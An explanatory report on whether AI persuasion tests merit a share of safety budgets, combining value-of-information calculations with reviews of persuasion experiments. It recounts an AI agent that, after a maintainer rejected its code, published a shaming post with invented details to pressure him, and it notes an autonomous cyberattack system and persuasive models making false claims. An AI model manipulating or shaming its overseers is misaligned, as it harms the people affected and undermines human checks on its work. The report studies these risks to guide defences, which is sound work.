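# Is it worth measuring how easily AI can manipulate people? The value of persuasion tests for allocating AI safety effort

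## What decision depends on how easily people can be manipulated?

Persuasion tests measure how far an artificial intelligence (AI) system can change what people believe or do. Typically, researchers ask members of the public for an opinion, let them talk to a chatbot that argues for one side, and then ask again. AI companies and government institutes run these tests alongside tests of other dangerous abilities, such as hacking or working for long stretches without supervision. All of these tests use limited money and staff. Whether persuasion tests deserve a share of these resources depends on what anyone would do differently after seeing the results, and the main option is to move protective effort from one kind of danger to another.

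Two kinds of danger compete for that effort. On the manipulation route, an AI system causes large-scale harm by getting people, such as voters, bank staff or the engineer who decides whether a program may run, to believe or do something. On the hard-power route, the harm comes through technical or physical means, such as a cyberattack or an AI system operating by itself on other people's machines, without anyone having to be persuaded. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that more than 100 experts helped prepare, also treats manipulation and cyberattack as separate risks and discusses separate countermeasures.

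### One case of each

An incident from February 2026 shows what the manipulation route can look like when the target is a single person. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* is an account by Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Maintainers decide which changes enter the software, and matplotlib required that a human who understood the change stand behind any new code. An AI agent (a program built on a language model that carries out long tasks on its own) submitted a change under the name MJ Rathbun, and Shambaugh rejected it. The agent then searched the internet for his past work and personal details and published a blog post accusing him of insecurity and prejudice, mixing real details with invented ones. Shambaugh took the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. He still did not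 accept it, and the agent later posted an apology. He thought it likely that no human had told the agent to do any of this, though he did not know who owned it until the operator came forward later.

Shambaugh was acting as an overseer, a person whose judgement is meant to check an AI system. If he had given in, the agent's code would have entered widely used software without the agent breaking into anything. Raters, auditors, safety evaluators and managers also act as overseers.

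The system that Google reported in late 2026 did not have to get past any such person. According to Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*, Google found an exposed server running a group of cooperating AI agents. The agents compared software before and after its security updates to find the weaknesses the updates had fixed, then wrote attacks on those weaknesses. The system could then launch the attacks without human intervention. Whoever ran the server seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google described this as the first case of its kind it had observed. As recently as February, Bengio and colleagues had written that nobody had yet reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world.

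### The defence budget and the testing budget

A company, government institute or charitable funder that wants to prevent such harm has to divide its budget between defences against manipulation and defences against hard power. To counter manipulation, it can train reviewers to recognise pressure and misleading argument, require approval from a second reviewer who has had no contact with the AI system, or build software that helps reviewers. *Project ideas* (Forethought, 2024) proposed AI that flags dishonest conversational tactics to the person on the receiving end. The usual defences against hard power are guarding a model's weights (the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model elsewhere), testing new models in isolated computing environments, and repairing software flaws before attackers find them.

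Some defences protect against both technical attacks and manipulation. An AI agent without permission to publish code or send messages outside the company cannot as easily attack a network or campaign against a reviewer. Logs of everything the agent does help investigators in either case. Requiring two people to approve any copying of model weights stops both a thief with one stolen password and an AI system that has persuaded one engineer. Spending on these measures is easier to justify because their value depends less on which threat turns out to be greater.

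How to divide the rest of the money between training reviewers and technical defences depends a lot on human manipulability, meaning how far, how lastingly and how reliably an AI system can change what people believe or do, for a given kind of person, setting and stake. If manipulability is low, more training for reviewers adds little safety, and the money does more good on the technical side. If it is high, some technical defences lose value because people control access to them. An isolated test environment, for example, contains a model only as long as no engineer agrees to open it. Bengio and colleagues also say that in scenarios where humans lose control of AI, manipulative content could help the systems evade oversight. The division also depends on how much harm a successful attack would do, what each defence costs and how well it works. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence for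 every proposed countermeasure to manipulation as mixed.

The testing budget is separate from the defence budget, and the two need not be divided in the same proportions. It funds work to find out which dangers are real, and is split between persuasion tests and tests of cyber or autonomous ability. Suppose an institute with 100 staff assigns 60 to defence against the hard-power route, 30 to defence against manipulation, and ten to testing (all these numbers are invented). If it knows fairly well what its models can do to a computer network but has little idea how well they can manipulate an engineer, it might sensibly put seven of the ten testers on persuasion, even though its defence staff are split two to one in favour of hard power.

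Linch (2026) describes roughly this state of knowledge in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*. He judges that people understand AI's persuasive abilities substantially worse than its abilities in cybersecurity or mathematics. But ignorance alone does not make a test worth running, because a result that leaves the 60 and the 30 unchanged adds nothing to this decision. Value-of-information theory offers a way to estimate, before running a test, how much its result is likely to improve the division.

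Real testing budgets of this kind exist. In 2025 the European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI law for general-purpose models, sought outside contractors to help it assess their risks. The Future of Life Institute, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, gave the total as €9.08 million, and SamuelK (2025), in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post by someone who works in EU procurement support, listed how the Office meant to divide it:

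| Area | Planned amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | €2.0 million | 22% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | €1.8 million | 20% |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million | 20% |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | 13% |
| Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million | 13% |
| Shared software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | 12% |

The sums for cyber offence and loss of control together are a little over three times the sum for manipulation. The comparison is rough because SamuelK's description of the loss-of-control work includes deceptive systems, and some of that testing would be relevant to manipulation too. Besides experiments, the European Commission's tender notice *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT* covers workshops to set out risk scenarios and thresholds, private evaluation tools, and complex studies on demand. It also refers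 to the Commission's power to request safeguards from a developer or restrict a model's availability, so a test result could in principle lead to a defence. Both money and staff are scarce. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports just over 40 people in the Office's AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

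People often use the terms persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion interchangeably. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes them. Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. It includes rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that the person can examine and reject. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion is not manipulation, because it forcibly narrows a person's choices.

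The blog post about Shambaugh used shame and made up motives for him, so it counts as manipulation. It is harder to say whether its invented details count as deception, because the definition requires deception to be deliberate and language models also make false statements by accident. Threatening to reveal a secret unless he accepted the code would have been coercion, which Shambaugh fears from later agents.

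Honest persuasion is hard to distinguish from manipulation in practice, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, and experiments on human manipulability usually count both. A researcher who sees a participant change an answer cannot easily tell whether a good argument or a trick caused it. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy". The broad measure also suits the decision about defences, because a one-sided selection of true facts can lead a reviewer to approve a dangerous change.

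Akbulut and colleagues measured how often a model uses manipulative tactics (propensity) and how much its attempts at influence change people (efficacy). They found that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. A company could therefore count the appeals to fear and guilt in thousands of transcripts and still not know how easily the model could manipulate its reviewers.

### Five things to measure

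Even efficacy is too broad a measure for deciding where to put defences. How easily people can be manipulated covers how large the effect is, how long it lasts, whether it leads people to act when acting takes effort or sacrifice, who the target is, and whether the AI system can get the target's attention. An experiment can measure any one of these and leave the others unknown.

Researchers usually report the size of an effect in percentage points on a scale of agreement from 0 to 100, and the figure depends on the comparison they choose. Akbulut and colleagues compared people who talked to a chatbot with people who read cards slanted towards one side, so their estimates show what the conversation adds to slanted reading. A comparison with people who had read nothing would measure something different. Akbulut and colleagues also counted people who crossed the midpoint separately from people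 who moved further in the direction they already leaned. The crossings matter more than the average shift for an overseer, who usually has to say yes or no.

To learn how long an effect lasts, researchers have to test the same people again weeks or months later. How long it must last to do harm depends on the kind of harm. A voter has to hold the new opinion until election day, but a code reviewer only has to be misled until they approve the code.

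People give up nothing by reporting an opinion, so some experiments also test whether they will act. In the public policy part of Akbulut and colleagues' study, participants could offer to sign a petition, and then to give some or all of a bonus ($3 in the United States) to a civic organisation, which the researchers later disclosed was fictitious. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured real donations to charity separately from changes of opinion, and found that AI outperformed skilled humans on both. But giving up $3 is a much smaller step than breaking an employer's security rules, and results for small steps may not hold for larger ones.

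Who is being manipulated matters because most participants in these studies are members of the public, often hired online for small paid tasks. Akbulut and colleagues ran studies in the United States, the United Kingdom and India on questions of policy, finance and health. Results differed between topics, and in most comparisons participants in India responded differently from the other two groups. Overseers may respond differently from all three groups. They know their subject and may be on their guard, but they also work with AI systems all day, under time pressure, and may come to trust those systems.

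Experiments tend to leave out the difficulty of getting attention, because the researchers have already paid participants for it. Outside an experiment, someone has to open the message and keep reading. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chatbot writes to a million voters, 2% of them reply, and the conversation changes the vote of 5% of those who do. That changes 1,000 votes. Now suppose an AI system sends work to 20 code reviewers, who must read all of it because that is their job, and it also wins over 5% of them. That produces one bad approval. A thousand votes would rarely decide a national election, but one approval could be enough to put a hidden flaw into widely used software.

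Informed people disagree sharply about how much AI will influence people. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. In October 2026, Elon Musk predicted that very persuasive superintelligences would win over many people at once, possibly including him. Forethought gives a reason to agree with Altman, which is that an AI system deployed across the world could gather far more experience of conversation than any human ever has. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes both men but argues that AI systems can win a debate but cannot make people listen. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the easy part and expects these systems to be held back by the difficulty of getting attention and then changing settled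 views. Bengio and colleagues add that people outside the laboratory have more to lose from being wrong and may hear competing views. Institutions can also limit influence, for instance by requiring a second signature. The two camps are partly addressing different questions, the first mostly what happens once a conversation has begun and the second whether it begins. Both could be right, and in that case the reviewers, who cannot decline the conversation, would need more protection than the voters.

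## How is the value of a test worked out before it is run?

A test result helps an institute only if it leads the institute to make a better choice than it would have made without the test. Before running the test, the institute can list the possible results, decide what it would do after each one, and estimate how much better that would be than its original choice. The value of the test is the average of these improvements, weighted by how likely each result is. If the test costs more than that, the institute should not run it.

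Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, set out this method for business decisions. They called it preposterior analysis because the analyst works out, before an experiment, what to believe and do after it. Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, developed the idea further in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Definitions vary a little. According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, Schlaifer had earlier used the expected gain in money, Raiffa and Schlaifer used the expected gain in utility (a number for how good an outcome is), and Howard used the most that a person should pay to find out. The three definitions agree for someone who cares only about the average outcome in money. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* says the methods are well established in health economics, where researchers use them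 to compare policies.

### Two plans and one unknown

Suppose an institute has to choose between two plans for its defence budget. The manipulation-heavy plan spends most of the money on training reviewers and adding second approvals. The hard-power-heavy plan spends most of it on isolated test environments and software repairs. The institute does not know how easily an AI system could manipulate people, such as an engineer who can open an isolated environment, when the stakes are high. For simplicity, manipulability is either high or low, and the institute thinks it has a 0.3 probability of being high. The table shows how much each plan would reduce risk, in arbitrary units. All the numbers in this example and its variations are invented.

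| Plan | If manipulability is high (probability 0.3) | If manipulability is low (probability 0.7) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation-heavy | 10 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Hard-power-heavy | 4 | 7 | 6.1 |

The expected value of the manipulation-heavy plan is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4, and that of the hard-power-heavy plan is 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 7 = 6.1. Without more information, the institute should therefore choose the hard-power-heavy plan, although there is a 30% chance that the other plan would have been better by 6 units.

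Now suppose the institute could learn the truth before choosing. With probability 0.3 it would learn that manipulability is high, switch plans and get 10 units. With probability 0.7 it would learn that manipulability is low, keep the hard-power-heavy plan and get 7. On average it would get 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 7 = 7.9 units, which is 1.8 more than the 6.1 it expects now. This difference is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). It comes entirely from the 0.3 chance that the institute switches plans and gains 6 units.

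The general formula is

$$\text{EVPI} = \sum_s P(s)\,\max_a U(a,s)\;-\;\max_a \sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s)$$

where *s* is a possible state of the world, *P(s)* is its probability, *a* is a plan, and *U(a,s)* is how good the plan turns out to be in that state. In words, pick the best plan separately for each state and average the results, then subtract the average for the one plan that is best overall.

No test of an unknown can be worth more than the EVPI for that unknown. The institute can therefore turn down a persuasion study without assessing its accuracy if the staff it needs could otherwise reduce risk by 2 units. If they could otherwise reduce risk by only 1 unit, the institute has to consider how accurate the study would be.

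The ceiling can be too high if it includes things nobody can learn in advance. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an engineer choosing between three protection systems of different strengths. Knowing everything, including the heaviest load the system will ever face, would be worth about €2.3 million. But the future load depends partly on chance, and knowing everything research could establish would be worth only €0.92 million. Attempts at manipulation also involve chance, such as which reviewer is on duty and how tired they are. A test can at best establish how easily an AI system manipulates reviewers in general, so "high" and "low" in the table should refer to that.

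The institute does not need to know the exact probability that manipulability is high. It needs to know whether the probability is above or below the switching point, where the two plans are equally good. If *p* is the probability that manipulability is high, the plans are equal when

$$10p + 2(1-p) = 4p + 7(1-p)$$

which gives *p* = 5/11, or about 0.45. The 5 is what the hard-power-heavy plan gains over the other plan if manipulability is low, and the 11 is that 5 plus the 6 it loses if manipulability is high. Two colleagues who put the probability at 0.1 and 0.4 disagree a lot about people, but they should choose the same plan.

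This is also why resolving a large uncertainty can be worth nothing. In the example from Straub and colleagues, the cheapest protection system costs €13 million, the middle one €15 million and the strongest €17 million. With expected damage included, the middle system has the lowest total cost, at €15.84 million. The engineer is equally unsure about the strength of all three. Learning the strength of the cheapest system is worth €459,000, because the engineer could save money by choosing it if it proved stronger than expected. Learning the strength of the most expensive system is worth nothing, because even if it could never fail, its €17 million cost would exceed the middle system's total.

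### What an imperfect test is worth

No experiment on people will show with certainty how reviewers behave when the stakes are high. Suppose the institute can run a test that comes out positive 80% of the time when manipulability is high and negative 80% of the time when it is low.

Imagine 100 institutes in this position. Manipulability is high in 30 of them, and the test is positive in 24 of those. Manipulability is low in the other 70, but the test is positive in 14 of those. Since 24 of the 38 positive results are correct, a positive result raises the probability of high manipulability from 0.3 to 24/38, or about 0.63. That is above the switching point, so an institute with a positive result should change to the manipulation-heavy plan. A negative result lowers the probability from 0.3 to 6/62, or about 0.10, so the institute should keep the plan it had.

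The test therefore changes the plan in 38 of the 100 cases. In 24 of them the change is right and gains 6 units, for a total of 144. In 14 it is wrong and loses 5 units, for a total of 70. The net gain is 74 units over 100 cases, or 0.74 each. This is the expected value of sample information (EVSI), the value of one particular imperfect test before subtracting its cost. The formula is

$$\text{EVSI} = \sum_x P(x)\,\max_a \sum_s P(s \mid x)\,U(a,s)\;-\;\max_a \sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s)$$

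where *x* is a possible test result, *P(x)* is the probability of getting it, and *P(s | x)* is the probability of state *s* once the result is in. In words, find the best plan after each possible result, average over the results, and subtract what the institute expects to get without the test.

If a test is right only 60% of the time, 18 of the 30 institutes with high manipulability get a positive result, and so do 28 of the 70 with low manipulability. A positive result raises the probability only to 18/46, or 0.39. This is below the switching point, so the institute keeps the hard-power-heavy plan whatever the result, and EVSI is zero even though the institute has learned something about people.

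| Accuracy of the test | Probability after a positive result | Best plan after a positive result | EVSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.39 | Hard-power-heavy | 0 |
| 70% | 0.50 | Manipulation-heavy | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.63 | Manipulation-heavy | 0.74 |
| 90% | 0.79 | Manipulation-heavy | 1.27 |
| 100% | 1.00 | Manipulation-heavy | 1.80 |

In this example, a test is worthless until its accuracy passes about 66%. Beyond that, every ten percentage points of accuracy add 0.53 units of value. This matters to an institute choosing between one good study and several poor studies of different questions, because halving the quality of a study can remove all of its value.

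Accuracy here means how well a test predicts the unknown that matters for the decision. An experiment with 10,000 members of the public might measure very precisely how far a chatbot moves their views on tax, yet predict with only 60% accuracy whether an engineer would break a security rule. Adding participants would not improve that prediction. Straub and colleagues show the same limit in their engineering example. As the engineer collects more measurements of the load, the value of the data rises towards the value of knowing the typical load exactly, but can never exceed it, because the measurements contain no information about the strength of the systems.

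A persuasion effect can be statistically significant and still leave the probability of high manipulability at 0.39. Raiffa and Schlaifer complained that statisticians treated the numbers .05 and .95 with "superstitious awe" while paying little attention to the consequences of a decision.

Straub and colleagues point out that the value of learning several things can be more or less than the sum of their separate values. Tests that are worthless separately can have some value together. Suppose the institute runs two tests that are each right 60% of the time, and that their errors are unrelated. If both come out positive, the probability of high manipulability rises to 0.49, which is just enough to change the plan, and the pair is worth about 0.09 units. Good tests tend to be worth less together than the sum of their separate values. Two separate tests that are each right 80% of the time are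 worth 1.01 units together, not 1.48, because the second often repeats what the institute already knows. If both tests use the same kind of participant and the same kind of topic, they will probably make the same mistakes, and the second will add less than in these examples.

### Can free information do harm?

EVSI was zero for the 60% test, and it can never be negative for an ideal reasoner. The British statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that such a reasoner can always expect to do at least as well by getting free information before choosing as by choosing at once. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back further. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proved a similar result in a note he never published, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson made a related argument about repeated bets in 1931, and the statistician L. J. Savage gave his own proof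 in 1954.

After the test, the institute could ignore the result and choose hard power every time, which would give it 6.1 units on average, the same as it expects without the test. If it instead chooses the best plan after each result, it does at least as well in every case, so its average cannot be lower. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government choosing tax rates to get the highest total income. If it can pick the best rates for each US state separately, the total will be at least as high as under the best single set of rates for the whole country. Torsell notes that the informed choice is strictly better unless the same options are best after every possible result. This makes precise the rule that information has value only if it could change the choice.

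Good's theorem relies on several assumptions that persuasion tests do not always meet. One is that getting the information takes no money or time and does not mean giving up other opportunities. Persuasion experiments use paid participants and skilled staff, so the institute has to compare EVSI with the cost of the test.

Looking at the evidence also must not change how well the options turn out. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, an online essay, gives the example of someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. Reading a plot summary first would spoil the novel, so the person is better off not looking. A persuasion test could have similar side effects. Taking part may make reviewers harder to fool, but publishing the tactics that worked could let an attacker use them. The institute would have to count these effects separately.

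The reasoner must also revise probabilities correctly after seeing the result, choose the option with the highest expected value, and expect to do both. A real institute is most likely to fail here. Suppose its managers believe that the 60% test is right 80% of the time. After a positive result, they will think the probability of high manipulability is 0.63 when it is really 0.39, and they will switch plans. Over 100 cases, they gain 108 units from correct switches and lose 140 from mistaken ones. They average 5.78 units, which is 0.32 less than without the test. A dramatic transcript of a chatbot persuading someone could mislead them in the same way if they treat it as strong evidence about reviewers.

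*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends Good's result to people who become more or less confident of something without learning anything for certain. Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem can still fail when people cannot tell exactly what evidence they have. They imagine a glance at an unmarked clock whose hand points in one of 60 directions. The glance narrows the position down to three neighbouring numbers, with the true one in the middle. If the true number is odd, the other two are even, and vice versa, so someone who looks before betting on odd or even will tend to bet on the wrong one.

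The clock example depends on the person not knowing which three numbers the glance has left open, since anyone who knew could work out that the middle one was right. Ahmed and Salow accept that other philosophers dispute whether evidence can work like this. An institute that reads a written test report is rarely in this position, because it knows the result. Its managers are much more likely to misjudge how accurate the test is.

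### Ranking one test above another

The value of a test depends on the decision it informs, so a test that is useless to one institute can be valuable to another. The mathematician David Blackwell studied when one experiment is at least as good as another for every decision-maker, whatever they believe and are choosing between.

If someone takes the results of the 80% test in the base example and reverses one in three at random, the altered results are right 60% of the time. The 60% test is therefore equivalent to a noisier copy of the 80% test. Anyone who has the 80% test could imitate the 60% test in this way, so they never do worse by having the better one. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online lecture with code, compares the same two levels of accuracy, starting from a probability of one half. The 80% test moves the probability to 0.8 or 0.2, and the 60%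 test moves it only to 0.6 or 0.4. A better test spreads the possible final probabilities further apart, but their average stays at the starting probability.

The harder part of the theorem is the converse. If one test is at least as good as another for every decision-maker, then the other is equivalent to a noisier copy of it. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) proved that a test is always at least as good as a noisier copy of it, and proved the converse for cases with two possible states. Sherman and Stein had established the full equivalence for experiments with a finite number of outcomes, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof without that restriction.

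Many pairs of tests have no such ranking, even when both measure the same thing. Suppose a sensitive persuasion test comes out positive 95% of the time when manipulability is high and 50% of the time when it is low. For a strict test, the corresponding rates are 50% and 5%. For the institute that starts at 0.3, a positive result on the sensitive test raises the probability to 0.449, just short of the switching point, so that test is worth nothing, while the strict test is worth about 0.73 units. Another institute has the same two plans but starts at 0.6, so without a test it would choose the manipulation-heavy plan. It wants a negative result it can trust before moving money away from reviewers, so the sensitive test is worth 0.82 units to it and the strict test only 0.10. Neither test is a noisier copy of the other, because the sensitive test misses fewer cases of high manipulability and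 the strict test raises fewer false alarms.

Persuasion and cyber tests are harder still to rank because they measure different abilities. A persuasion test could measure whether a model can persuade an engineer to grant access to a network, while a cyber test could measure whether it can break in. Adding noise to the results of either test, even a perfect one, cannot produce an accurate version of the other. More capable models may be better at both, so a result on one ability may be some evidence about the other, but not enough to reproduce the other test. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) explains that an experiment that is best for one decision may fail to separate two states that matter for another, and then Blackwell's method cannot rank it above an experiment that does separate them.

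Wang (2026), in *Complementary Information Sources*, describes a case in which the world can be in one of three states. One source reveals whether it is in state one, and another reveals whether it is in state three. Each source is better for some decisions, so someone who will face several kinds of decision benefits from access to both, even if they can consult only one each time. Similarly, an institute would want persuasion results when deciding whether to train reviewers and cyber results when deciding which servers to isolate.

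Once the institute has a particular decision to make, it can still compare the two tests by calculating EVSI for each. Suppose the payoff of the hard-power-heavy plan also depends on whether the model's cyber ability is strong or weak, and that the two are equally likely whatever the model's manipulability. Strong ability adds 3 units to that plan, because technical defences then prevent more harm, and weak ability subtracts 3. The other plan is unaffected. If a perfect cyber test shows that ability is weak, the hard-power-heavy plan is worth only 3.1 units on average, so the institute should switch to the manipulation-heavy plan, which is worth 4.4. This gains 1.3 units half the time, so the cyber test is worth 0.65. The persuasion test that is right 80% of the time is still worth 0.74, slightly more. But if cyber ability adds or subtracts 4 units instead of 3, the cyber test is worth 1.15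 and becomes the better choice, even though the accuracy of both tests is unchanged.

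## How far can AI move people in controlled conversations?

The value of another persuasion test depends partly on what earlier ones have established. Since late 2024, several large experiments have randomly assigned people to talk with a persuasive chatbot or to join a control group. Because the assignment was random, a clear difference between the groups at the end is an effect of the conversation.

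### AI against skilled human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) directly compares AI with skilled humans. The paper, the November revision of *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, covers four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten positions on British policy, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI model. The control group talked with an AI model about a neutral, non-political topic, so the comparison removes any effect of simply chatting with a machine.

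The AI persuaders were leading models from late 2025 and early 2026, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, all instructed to argue with facts and evidence. In the first two experiments, they moved opinion 13.9 percentage points further than the control conversation did, a larger effect than any group of humans achieved.

| Human persuaders | Background | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
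| Random laypeople | Members of the public from an online panel | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | World championship debaters | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Staff of a UK fundraising firm, typically with about 10,000 career conversations | 5.9 |

The human persuaders had time to prepare and a financial incentive to do well. The debaters researched their issues in advance, practised for about an hour and a half with real participants, and could win bonuses of £1,000. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week ahead. The debaters still trailed the AI models by 4.6 points in the main comparison, and by 6.0 points when the researchers compared them only with the models in the same experiment.

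For dividing a defence budget, AI's full effect of 13.9 points matters more than its lead over skilled people. A reviewer who talks to an AI system is exposed to the full effect, whether or not a champion debater could have done better. The lead helps answer the narrower question of how much AI adds to existing threats. A fraudster who can hire skilled people gains only the few extra points by switching to AI, plus any savings on wages.

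An average shift also doesn't show how many people change sides. In an invented example, 100 reviewers rate a proposed change from 0 to 100 and approve it if they rate it above 50, and an AI system raises every rating by 14 points. If the initial ratings are evenly spread, 14 reviewers switch from rejection to approval. If all the reviewers start at 20, none of them switch, and if they all start at 40, all 100 do. The institute would need to know its reviewers' initial ratings to estimate the probability of a bad approval from the average shift.

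### Speed, length and the number of claims

The AI models wrote 294 words per message on average and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. To find out whether this explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they slowed some of the AI models to about 92 seconds per reply and limited them to about 55 words. They also gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their results, and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The coached debaters trailed the unrestricted AI by 4.1 points and the restricted AI trailed it by 4.2, so the AI was no better than a coached debater at human speed and length.

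The restriction also cut the number of fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, which suggests that false claims helped too. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were less accurate. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

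The evidence about speed and length is strong because the researchers imposed the restriction at random. The evidence about claims is weaker because the restriction changed several things at once and the pattern across the 13 groups is only a correlation. Hackenburg and colleagues cannot tell whether each extra claim convinces people a little more, whether a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that convinces a given person, or whether people take quantity as a sign of a good case. The chat program also limited the human persuaders, who could not paste in text or type while they waited for a reply. A campaigner who could paste in prepared answers might close some of the gap.

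The restrictions cut the AI's effect by 4.2 points, from 13.9 to 9.7, so it was still persuasive. If reviewers responded as these participants did, requiring AI systems to write to them briefly and slowly would remove roughly 30% of the effect. That is worth having for such an easy measure, but it would not replace a second approval.

These results concern persuasion in the broad sense, since the instructions asked the models to use facts and evidence. It is less clear how much more a model could sway people through deceit or pressure. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, told one model to use made-up information and found no significant gain in persuasion. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of lying. Nobody in these experiments faced threats or public shaming of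 the kind Shambaugh faced.

### What makes one model more persuasive than another

Earlier comparisons had produced conflicting results about whether AI or humans were more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was negligible, at 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09).

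That average combines results from different models and formats. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old by then. Seven of the 12 tested a single written message rather than a conversation. When Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for model, format and topic together, AI did much better in conversations than in single messages. However, the same analysis found that GPT-3 did better than GPT-4, and they warn that 12 comparisons may be too few to separate the effects of so many factors.

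In the 2025 levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 adults in the United Kingdom talk with 19 models about 707 political issues. Conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the gain was 52%. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The gap in the levers study was only about three points, which a smaller experiment could easily miss.

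The researchers then varied the models and their instructions. The table gives the change in persuasive effect from each variation.

| Variation | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024, thought to be equal in size | +3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of several draft replies: open models | +2.3 |
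| The same selection: commercial models | +0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | +2.3 |
| Information about the person | +0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o in the second row apparently differed only in post-training, the further training that shapes how a finished model behaves. Yet their persuasiveness differed by more than the 3.2 points that Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. An institute therefore cannot assume that last year's result still holds for a model of the same name and size.

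A developer's control over its own best model also gives limited protection, because anyone with modest resources could make a small open model more persuasive. The selection method in the third row raised one with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, which made it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

More persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. The share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower for the March version of GPT-4o than for the August one. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining everything that worked gave a maximum effect of 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 points across all the conditions they tested. At that maximum, about 30% of claims were inaccurate.

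Together, the two sets of experiments establish that when a volunteer in an online study discusses a policy issue with a capable model for about ten minutes, their opinion immediately moves by roughly 9 to 14 points. The 2026 models stayed below the maximum estimated a year earlier. The comparison is loose because the issues and questions differed, but it gives no sign of a sudden jump. Another experiment of this kind would probably find an effect in or near the same range, so an institute that already expects this would learn little from running it.

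### Which people, on which subjects

The range does not hold for every subject. Lin and colleagues published experiments on three national elections in *Nature* in 2025. They randomly assigned participants to a model that argued for one of the two main candidates in the United States, Canada or Poland, as a co-author explained in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary, reports that more than 5,800 people took part in the candidate experiments and 500 in one on a local ballot measure in the United States.

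*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises an experiment with more than 2,300 Americans in which a chatbot conversation in favour of Kamala Harris or Donald Trump raised support for that candidate by 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift was more than 10 points, presumably because most Americans had already made up their minds about Trump and few had thought as hard about psychedelics. The 2 to 3 points measure support, not votes, but Vargiu and Nai note that they exceed the average effect of political advertising.

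People who start out opposed move furthest. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the chatbots moved a candidate's opponents more than the candidate's existing supporters. In the levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a maximum effect of 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among people who disagreed at first. Part of the reason is that someone who already rates a policy at 90 out of 100 can rise by only ten points. Still, initial disagreement did not protect people from being persuaded, which is a concern for an overseer who begins by rejecting a change.

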